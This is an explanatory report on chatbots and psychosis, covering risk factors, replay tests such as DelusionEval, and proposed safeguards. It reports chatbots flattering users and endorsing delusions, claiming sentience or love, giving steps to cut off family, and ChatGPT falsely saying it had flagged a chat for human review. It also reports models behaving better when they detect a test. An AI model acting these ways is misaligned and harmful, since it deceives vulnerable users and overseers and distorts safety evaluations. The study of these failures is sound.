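Some people who use chatbots will become psychotic by coincidence, and more will as chatbots become more popular. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites figures from RAND, a research institute, showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins around that age. If chatbots had no effect, and people about to become psychotic used them as much as their peers did, about 22% of new cases in that age group would still involve someone who had asked AI for such advice.

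Clinicians' impressions differ. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. But in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center says he expected a wave of patients that never came.

Both impressions could be accurate. At Vanderbilt's rate of one patient in 7,700, a clinic with 2,000 patients would probably see no cases in more than three years. Another clinic might see two or three by chance. Torous's experience is evidence against the idea that psychiatric services are full of such patients, but it can't rule out a small increase, or harm to people who never see a psychiatrist.

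### Who seems to be at risk?

First-episode psychosis is the clearest risk factor in these studies. It was present in 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, compared with 8 of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

This need not mean that people in early psychosis are more vulnerable to chatbots. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the research, notes that first-episode patients may have longer initial interviews, which gives clinicians more opportunity to learn about their chatbot use. Clinicians might never ask a known patient who relapses about chatbots.

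The patients with AI psychosis were also younger than the others, with a median age of 27.5, but this may largely reflect the finding about first episodes, which tend to happen early in adult life. The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions or suicide attempts, but the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real difference.

Previous mental illness other than psychosis may matter more than some accounts suggest. Morrin and colleagues found that 52 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves (54.7%) reported a psychiatric diagnosis, and eight of them had a psychotic disorder. The share across all reports was 32.4%, which seems to fit the support group's claim that most of its members had no history of mental illness, but that figure includes reports from relatives and friends, whose form did not ask about diagnoses. The patient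 described by Pierre and colleagues had never been psychotic, but her records listed depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Hudon and Stip propose further risk factors, including loneliness, trauma, lack of sleep, drug use and long sessions alone at night, but acknowledge that the evidence is at an early stage. Several of these factors also raise the risk of psychosis in people who never use a chatbot, so their presence in a patient's history doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed.

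## Do newer chatbots behave the same way?

Most of the chatbot messages in the logs came from GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In late January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed it on 13 February 2026, but developers could still use the model in their own programs through the API.

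GPT-5, the source of most of the other identifiable messages, left ChatGPT on the same day for most users. When Moore and colleagues posted their paper in March, few people could still choose either of the two models it described. The paper could not establish whether GPT-5 was any better. Later tests suggest that the best newer models endorse delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, but that some recent ones have barely improved.

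### Replaying the conversations to newer models

The most direct evidence comes from *DelusionEval*, a test Moore and colleagues published in August 2026. They split the logs into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages and kept 589 of them, from 18 of the 19 participants.

A newer model receives an excerpt up to the user's first message and writes a reply. It then receives the excerpt up to the user's second message, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own, and writes another. This repeats for each user message, so an excerpt of 20 messages yields about ten replies, none of which affects what comes later.

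The team tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They had picked each excerpt to test one of 16 behaviours from the original codebook, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to judge whether each reply showed that behaviour. They also scored the original replies for comparison.

Every model scored lower than the original replies on sycophantic, delusional, relationship and harm-facilitating behaviour. In the delusional category, the original replies scored 86.2%, GPT-4o scored 50.3% when the team reran it on the same excerpts, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 showed the smallest reduction, to 70.0%. Rates of facilitating harm ranged from 0% for two small versions of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for Grok 4.20, just below the original replies' 11.7%.

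The category totals hide some large differences between behaviours. The table gives the share of replies from selected models that showed each of five behaviours.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
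| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 14.9% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Its 15.6% rate for the whole delusional category comes mostly from metaphysical language, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the excerpts that tested for it. Metaphysical language alone is less worrying than agreeing that the user has supernatural powers.

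Grok 4.20 facilitated violence and expressed friendship slightly more often than the original chatbots (60.0% against 57.7% for friendship). The finding that every model improved is therefore true of the categories but not of every behaviour within them.

Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B had low rates of nearly every behavior measured, including discouraging self-harm, so a model can score well on delusions and still be of little use to someone in danger.

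### Newer, larger and slower models

Newer models did not always score better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3% in the delusional category. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell with GPT-5.4. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, compared with 47.7% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Larger models did not always behave better, either. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed romantic interest about a third as often as the much larger Opus 4.7 and discouraged self-harm slightly more often.

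Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. High reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's delusional score by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Alibaba publishes the reasoning of its Qwen models, so the team could see how it sometimes went wrong. The larger Qwen model often treated a conversation as creative writing, and then seemed to treat almost anything as permitted. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot. The model reasoned that it should not claim to be scientifically sentient, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

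Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies because the models came out at different times. This is a good reason not to compare GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, because the tested versions of those two models are dated only four days apart in March.

### Why the original replies look worst

The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% overstates the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The team picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour often, at first taking only those in the top tenth. A chatbot's replies vary between attempts, so if researchers select its worst replies and run the same model again, the new replies will usually look better.

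Rerunning GPT-4o gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its score fell by 36 percentage points, even though it had written most of the original replies. **Comparing the two models on the same test is fairer, and there GPT-5.4 scored 34.7 points lower than GPT-4o, about half of the apparent improvement.** The 95% interval for that difference is 27.7 to 41.6 points, so the improvement is large even at the low end.

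Selection may not account for all 36 points. The team tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o through the API, whereas many participants talked to later versions in ChatGPT, which adds hidden instructions and can carry memories between conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that these features, which the test lacked, may have made the real conversations worse, in which case the test underestimates how often chatbots behave this way in practice.

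For the two protective behaviours, the selection favours the original chatbot instead. The team picked excerpts in which it had discouraged harm, so its original score of 25.0% is inflated. GPT-5.4 still scored higher, at 63.2%. GPT-4o scored about 22% when run again, and GPT-4 Turbo scored only 13.2%.

Because the test uses fixed transcripts, another chatbot may have spent many messages agreeing that the user is a prophet before a newer model receives the conversation. The newer model might never have let the conversation get that far, or it might have reached the same point through its own small concessions. The test cannot detect such concessions because the original replies replace the model's own at every step. The user might also have written something different if the chatbot had resisted from the start.

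The excerpts may also look like a test to a chatbot. To protect participants, they use invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which can look odd in a love scene. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Those audits are not about delusions, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changes behaviour. But if models behave better when they detect a test, scores for newer models will look too good.

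The results on harm depend on very few people. The excerpts for facilitating violence come from four participants, and those for discouraging self-harm come from six. But the main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the team left out any one participant. It would also help to have people check the judge's labels on the newer models' replies, because the judge and the model that did best are both from OpenAI, and the published agreement figures for the judge come from messages in the original logs.

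### Do long conversations weaken safeguards?

The 20-message excerpts are short compared with the participants' longest conversations, so the team also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier messages. As noted above, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm then rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This result applies only to GPT-5.4, one of the best models in the test.

Each excerpt contains or follows a suicidal statement, but the 30.0% covers GPT-5.4's replies to all the user's messages, and some of those messages may be about other things. It therefore does not mean that GPT-5.4 ignored three in ten suicidal statements. The rise to 41.1% is also hard to interpret because the two figures come from partly different conversations, since only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add. The team repeated the analysis with a constant set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence,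 but not for self-harm.

The team also fitted a regression that controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and 6 in relationship behaviour, and a fall of about 4 in discouraging harm. The team found no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a long conversation history depends on the model. One researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models none, part or all of this conversation, followed by a worrying message, such as a plan to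 stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk, more safety |

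GPT-4o changed the most. Its average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full conversation. It denied being conscious when asked with no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so its score had little room to rise. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, Grok gave him steps for doing so.

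The two safer models often used the history to help the user. They had no way to detect that another model had written the earlier replies, and they took responsibility for those replies so that a change of course would feel less like a betrayal.

The study also distinguishes praise from agreement with a delusion. GPT-4o praised Lee only mildly but readily agreed with his beliefs, and praise was not reliably correlated with risk across the models. A company could therefore reduce flattery without making its chatbot much less likely to support a delusion.

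A longer history made GPT-5.2 safer but GPT-5.4 less safe, possibly because the messages were different. Nearly all the prompts that Nicholls and colleagues used were alarming, and a long history gives the model more evidence that the user is ill. The participants' real messages were often as bland as "Of course", and the easiest way to reply to those is to continue as before. This explanation is untested. The comparison is also fairly weak because Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented conversation and usually collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and prompt.

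### How soon do chatbots notice?

A chatbot may recognise a user's delusion too late. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, has some mildly odd experiences, and gradually becomes psychotic, with a delusion that involves the AI. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

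The three Claude 4.5 models first did so between days 3 and 6, and two versions of GPT-5.1 on days 7 and 14. GPT-4o took until day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, until day 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The difference between Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, suggests that a company can change this behaviour a great deal in one generation.

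Chatbots that recognized the problem did not always respond in the same way. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, even after starting to describe his experiences in clinical terms. GPT-5.1 offered a lot of comfort and continued the conversation. The Claude 4.5 models told him to step away on at least 23 of the 30 days.

Sterna and colleagues describe the earliest warning, which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave on day 3, as premature. A person with mild symptoms who is told to leave may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The fixed script cannot show whether this would happen, because the simulated user sends the next message whatever the chatbot replies.

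### The app and the API can give different answers

Most of these tests ran models through the API, but people usually talk to a chatbot in an app or on a website. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether this matters by having Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, play users with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas. In half of the 56 conversations, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT. The other half used API versions that OpenAI provides to match ChatGPT. Each conversation had 20 turns, and two assistants graded every reply.

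GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, counting both how often it occurred and how strong it was. It also referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller. If that is still true of OpenAI's later models, API tests such as *DelusionEval* make them look a little safer than they are in ChatGPT.

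In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The two suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 increasingly towards the end, when the user was usually in a worse state. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more than it challenged them. Each combination had only 14 conversations and agreement between the graders was moderate, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact size.

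The same API model also changed within two months. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on these prompts. By early October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor.

An update probably explains the reversal. OpenAI compared versions from 15 August and 3 October on deliberately difficult conversations in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the model's safety report. The score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926 out of 1, and the score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Both versions were called GPT-5, so an undated test result may be for a version that no longer exists.

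### Models released since these tests

Companies have already replaced the models in DelusionEval, and most of the evidence on the current ones comes from those companies. Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI's standard pre-release tests have included delusions, psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including severe cases where the danger lies in the wider context rather than an explicit request. Delusional conversations often fit that description, but the result covers many kinds of harm, not only delusions.

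Anthropic's results suggest little recent change. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic had earlier reported that Opus 5 performed about as well on user wellbeing as Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, a model included in DelusionEval.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were somewhat worse than earlier models at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that its own app gives the model. Anthropic also credits these instructions with making Mythos 5.1 safer in the app. They don't protect people who use the same models through another company's product, unless that company writes similar instructions.

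Reducing sycophancy can also have drawbacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies.

Most of these comparisons are between a company's new model and its previous one, on the company's own test, so they cannot be converted into DelusionEval scores. They also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another generation on 9 November. The independent test by Nepal and colleagues included some recent models but covered only suicide and self-harm. Running DelusionEval on each new model, in the app as well as through the API, would show whether the gains on delusions have lasted.

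## What did the authors recommend, and would it work?

Moore and colleagues made four main proposals: general-purpose chatbots should not claim to be sentient or express affection, companies should share data on harm, methods for measuring crises should be open, and crisis responders might step into dangerous conversations. Nobody has yet tested any of these on real users. The case against romantic messages and claims of sentience is fairly good, but a ban on friendliness would be hard even to define. Companies have added their own safeguards, but nearly all the published evidence on them is about what the chatbot writes rather than what happens to the user.

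### Should chatbots avoid affection and claims of sentience?

Moore and colleagues argue that these messages gave participants a reason to keep talking and led to other delusions. For example, a user who believes the chatbot is conscious may then believe they have made impossible discoveries with its help. The team inferred this order of events from reading the logs, and it doesn't fit all of them. The participant who claimed to see into the future started from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and a chatbot that never mentioned feelings could have made the same mistake.

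The best evidence for the proposal is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer chatbots made people slightly more likely to think AI is conscious. But some people benefit from a warm chatbot. Staff in the Danish psychiatric services recorded patients who used one to relieve loneliness. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. That trial can't show whether warmth was the reason, and unlike ChatGPT, the chatbot was built for therapy.

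A chatbot can probably be kind to users without confirming their delusions. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between distressed users and six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, but GPT-5.5 was less dismissive of the user's feelings in the delusional exchanges the team compared. On a scale from 0 to 2, where higher means more dismissive, it scored 0.38 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. The size of that gap is uncertain because human raters agreed poorly about dismissiveness.

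The same study suggests that agreeing with a delusion is a bigger problem than sympathy, though sympathy also carries some risk. When a model had accepted a deluded user's premises several times in a row, it was less likely to refer the user to help. Accepting the user's premises had no such effect in conversations without delusions. Long runs of emotional validation were linked to fewer referrals in both kinds of conversation.

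The proposal covers platonic attachment as well as romance, but the study's coding of friendship was unreliable. The human raters confirmed only one of the six chatbot messages that the annotator model had flagged as friendly (a precision of .17), and the model missed two of the three messages that the raters considered friendly. Agreement between the model and the raters was barely better than chance (a kappa of .03), and the raters' agreement with one another was also low (.11). If people who helped to write the definition can't agree on what counts as a chatbot expressing friendship, a company could hardly enforce a ban on it. The codes for romance and sentience are far more reliable, so it would make sense to start with those.

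Novelists and game players have good reasons to ask a chatbot for love scenes or conscious robots. Moore and colleagues reply that one participant began by generating fiction and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Several other logs also began with stories or science fiction. These cases show that writing fiction with a chatbot can lead to delusion. The study can't estimate how often this happens, because it has no data on the many people who do so without harm.

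A rule based on the codebook's distinction between roleplay with the user and text written for someone else could help. It would let a chatbot write a love story about two characters but not play the user's lover. Some adults would still object to losing romantic roleplay, and they could move to a companion app, where manipulative replies may be more common.

The recommendation assumes that a chatbot's claim to be sentient is false. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and some people would consider a flat denial just as unjustified. The study's code for such claims also covers questions such as "Do I feel angry?" if they clearly imply that the chatbot might have feelings, so a rule based on it could prevent honest discussion of an open question.

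A narrower rule would avoid most of this dispute. It would let the chatbot say that experts disagree about whether AI could be conscious, but not that it loves the user or has awakened. Even someone who thinks machine consciousness is possible should give little weight to what a chatbot says about itself. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o's answer changed with the length of the conversation.

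A sudden ban could also harm people who are already attached to a chatbot. If it stopped expressing affection overnight, users who feared that the company would erase it might take the change as proof that this had happened. Companies would need to plan for this, perhaps by having the chatbot explain the change.

### Should companies share what they know?

Moore and colleagues had to rely on volunteers, whereas companies can search their own users' conversations. The team wants companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. It also wants the data to include borderline events, meaning worrying patterns of use that did not lead to reported harm.

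The borderline events may be the most valuable part, because conversations that looked similar but ended well would provide part of the comparison group that the study lacks.

Privacy is the main difficulty. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues could reliably anonymise only short excerpts. A company would face the same problem with far more conversations, and the long ones matter most here. Secure access would reduce the risk, but researchers would still read intimate conversations that users probably never agreed to share.

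One partial solution is to share labels without the text. Mehta and colleagues point out that their analysis of influence needs only a yes or no for each message, so others could do similar work without seeing what anyone wrote. But nobody could then check the labels, which for some codes are wrong more often than right.

Companies also don't usually learn what happens to users after they stop chatting. A log may contain signs of psychosis but not a later hospital admission. Clinicians could supply some of the missing information, and Aquilina and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients, where relevant, how chatbots have responded to their unusual beliefs. Linking those answers to company data would require the patient's consent.

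The team also asks companies to publish their safety experiments in peer-reviewed venues whatever the results. Otherwise a company can choose which results the public sees, and when. In October 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5's low score for difficult mental health conversations together with an updated version's much higher score. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the low score, but a publication rule would matter most when a company has a bad result and no improvement to announce.

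Peer review is slow, though. The two main models in the chat logs were already gone from ChatGPT when Moore and colleagues posted their preprint. Companies would do better to publish results when they release a model and submit them for review afterwards.

### Should the measuring methods be open?

Companies use language models to estimate how many users are in crisis, and Moore and colleagues want them to disclose their methods and check the results by hand. All such tools, including the team's own, make mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures for rare conditions. Without the definitions and error rates, outsiders can't tell whether those figures changed because users' health changed or because the company changed its method.

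Openness has some risks. Mehta and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could be used to profile vulnerable people or make harmful conversations more engaging. A company could avoid much of this risk by publishing its definitions, error rates and a set of invented test conversations, while keeping the detection software private.

### Could crisis responders join the conversation?

Moore and colleagues doubt that giving people a crisis line number is enough, because some participants were in crisis repeatedly. They suggest that trained responders could review flagged chats and write to the user directly. They call this an option to explore and acknowledge that flagging conversations accurately is hard.

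A responder could do things that chatbots rarely do, such as asking why someone doesn't want to call for help, and the user wouldn't have to make a phone call. But because crises are rare, most flagged conversations could be false alarms.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in crisis in a given week, and that a detector finds 90% of them. These figures, like those for false alarms and reviewing time below, are assumptions for the sake of the example. For every million users:

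1. There are 1,000 people in crisis, and the detector flags 900 of them.
2. The other 999,000 people are not in crisis. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, that makes 9,990 false alarms.
3. The total is 10,890 flags, of which 900 are correct, or about 8%.

The table compares this with a detector that makes a tenth as many false alarms. The last two rows assume 900 million weekly users, five minutes to review each flag, and a 40-hour working week.

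| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per million users | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms per million users | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 47% |
| Flags per week, all users | 9.8 million | 1.7 million |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 20,400 | About 3,600 |

These reviewers would only read the flagged chats. Talking to the people in crisis would take many more.

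False alarms are a much smaller problem for some kinds of crisis than for others. In the chat logs, the annotator model wrongly flagged 12 of about 181,000 user messages as suicidal, or one in 15,000. The rate is probably this low because the model applied a strict standard, so it may have missed many less explicit statements.

The same tool would be nearly useless as an alarm for delusions. It flagged 27,677 user messages as delusional, and human raters rejected a third of those they checked. If a third of all the flags were wrong, the tool mislabelled roughly 6% of the messages that weren't delusional. At that rate, a million ordinary messages would produce about 60,000 false alarms, while by OpenAI's estimate only about 100 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The error rate would probably be lower for ordinary users, who seldom write anything close to a delusion, but even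 a tenth of that rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms.

Each false alarm also means a stranger reads a private conversation for no good reason. Mehta and colleagues add that automated labels could stigmatise people or lead to account restrictions. They say religious and figurative statements are especially easy to misclassify, and they want any such system to include human review and a way to contest decisions.

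An uninvited responder could also make a delusion worse. Three of the 19 participants believed that someone was watching them, and a stranger who entered the chat would confirm that belief. It would be safer to ask users in advance whether they want this kind of help.

Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT, from a publicly reported case. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When the man asked ChatGPT to report the episode, it said it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, and one reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and staffing support teams properly.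 Both would be much easier than recruiting thousands of crisis responders.

### Testing for recovery and gradual escalation

Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier delusional replies were the strongest influence on its later ones. They conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. With billions of messages a week, some bad replies are inevitable.

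*DelusionEval* already tests something close to this, and GPT-5.4's very low rate of endorsing delusions on it shows that recovery is possible. But a good test should also measure what the user does next, because a chatbot could pass every test by disagreeing firmly and the user could still switch to a more agreeable one. Mehta and colleagues did not model the effect of refusals and corrections, and they cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

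Recovery can also be incomplete. A research assistant in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. That reply would have received full marks on a test that only counted referrals to help.

Mehta and colleagues also suggest watching for beliefs that escalate over many turns, since no single message may look alarming. OpenAI has started to do this for some risks. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would do little for someone whose growing delusion involved none of these.

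### Do prompts that check for delusions help?

Aquilina and colleagues ran the most detailed test of possible remedies. They invented 30 users based on features of 40 publicly reported cases, and had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations. The user became steadily more distressed and, in the last four turns, spoke of self-harm or harming others. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without.

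Some models were much less likely to refer the user to help when the conversation involved a delusion. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, did so at least once during the last four turns in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% with one. It still detected the distress. When asked to assess it, all the models rated the user as at least moderately distressed in nearly every case, with or without a delusion.

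The team then tried seven changes to the four open models, which had the most room to improve. Most of them added a step before each reply:

| Added step | Result |
|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | More referrals to help, but no less harmful content in delusional conversations |
| Assess distress, then plan a reply | More referrals |
| Assess whether the user is delusional | No clear effect |
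| Assess delusion, then plan a reply | More referrals and less confirmation of delusions |
| Plan a reply, without an assessment | No clear effect |
| Summarise the conversation | Fewer referrals |
| None, but a permanent safety instruction | More referrals |

A remedy for ordinary distress may fail when there is a delusion, as the first row shows. Without a delusion, assessing distress multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. A delusion raised that multiplier by a factor of 2.69, to 0.97, which left almost no benefit.

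Having the chatbot assess delusion and then plan its reply was the only change that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions. Confirmation also fell with the permanent safety instruction, but not significantly, and the effect may have been too small to detect. The instruction is much simpler because it needs no extra step for each reply.

The more serious weakness is that the successful method relies on the model to recognise delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the others. The models that most needed the check were often the worst at it. A separate, more capable model could do the checking, but that would cost more, and anyone running an open model on their own computer could leave out the check.

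*AI Psychosis* (2026) also reports that an intervention based on the current state of the conversation reduced the amplification of delusional language. Like the prompts, it requires no retraining, so a company could add it to an existing chatbot. Both studies are consistent with the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. None of this work involved real users with delusions, and the simulated conversations were far shorter than most conversations that led to harm.

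### Safeguards in ChatGPT

OpenAI has introduced several safeguards since 2025. The table gives the results in its own announcements.

| Safeguard | What it does | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5 (October 2025) | Responds better to psychosis, mania, suicide and emotional reliance | 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Crisis routing (2025) | Moves sensitive conversations to a safer model | None given separately |
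| Break reminders (2025) | Suggests a pause during long sessions | None |
| Trusted Contact (May 2026) | Alerts a person the user has chosen | None |
| Safety summaries (May 2026) | Carries warning signs into later conversations | 39% more safe replies for suicide and self-harm, 52% more for harm to others |

The 65% to 80% is OpenAI's estimate of the improvement over the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller reduction in undesired replies (39% to 52%) and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary use. The results for safety summaries also come from internal tests, and OpenAI doesn't make clear in the announcement whether the percentages are relative increases or percentage points.

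Aquilina and colleagues found that summarising a conversation made referrals less common. This is probably because a general summary can repeat the delusion to the model as if it were background information. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to contain only facts relevant to safety, so they may avoid this problem.

Break reminders are the least convincing safeguard. Someone who thinks they are saving the world, or who is in love with the chatbot, has a strong reason to ignore them. Reminders might still help at an earlier stage, particularly with lost sleep, but OpenAI would have to publish data on what people do after seeing one for outsiders to know.

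ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is the closest existing equivalent to the crisis responders that Moore and colleagues propose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the case, if possible in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message with no details of the chat. Parents can already receive similar alerts about teenagers' accounts.

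The design deals with several of the objections to crisis responders because the user agrees in advance, a person checks each alert before it goes out, and the contact is someone the user knows. But it only helps people who have set it up, and few may know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that there had been "good adoption" but gave no figures.

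Suicide prevention experts had mixed views. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside said that people in her organisation's focus groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts, wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and doubted that a chatbot could persuade them to reach out.

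Trusted Contact also responds only to signs of self-harm. It would not alert anyone about a user who was planning a wedding with a chatbot or warning space agencies about the future, although a friend's doubts might help more at that stage than in a later crisis. Extending it to delusions would bring back the problem of false alarms, and users would need to choose a contact before they stopped trusting the people around them.

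## How did the press, companies and governments respond?

Journalists began reporting the study in mid-March 2026. Most explained that the participants had reported harm, but some left out that most of the messages came from one model, and hardly any explained that the study could not establish cause. OpenAI objected to the choice of participants. The state companion chatbot laws in force at the time covered suicide and disclosure, but did not stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious or in love when talking to adults.

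### The first reports

The Financial Times was among the first to cover the study. On 18 March, the Indian newspaper Business Standard summarised the Financial Times story (Singh, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*). The Logic and Entrepreneur followed on 19 March and Futurism on 20 March. On 23 March, O'Donnell (2026) wrote about the subject in MIT Technology Review (*The hardest question to answer about AI-fueled delusions*).

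Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced the study a month later, on 20 April. The table compares the announcement with four of the news reports.

| Account | Rate of flattery or affirmation | Participants had reported harm? | Mostly GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, relaying the *Financial Times* | Nearly two-thirds | Yes, in OpenAI's reply | Yes |
| Patriquin in The Logic | More than 70% | Yes | No, names only ChatGPT |
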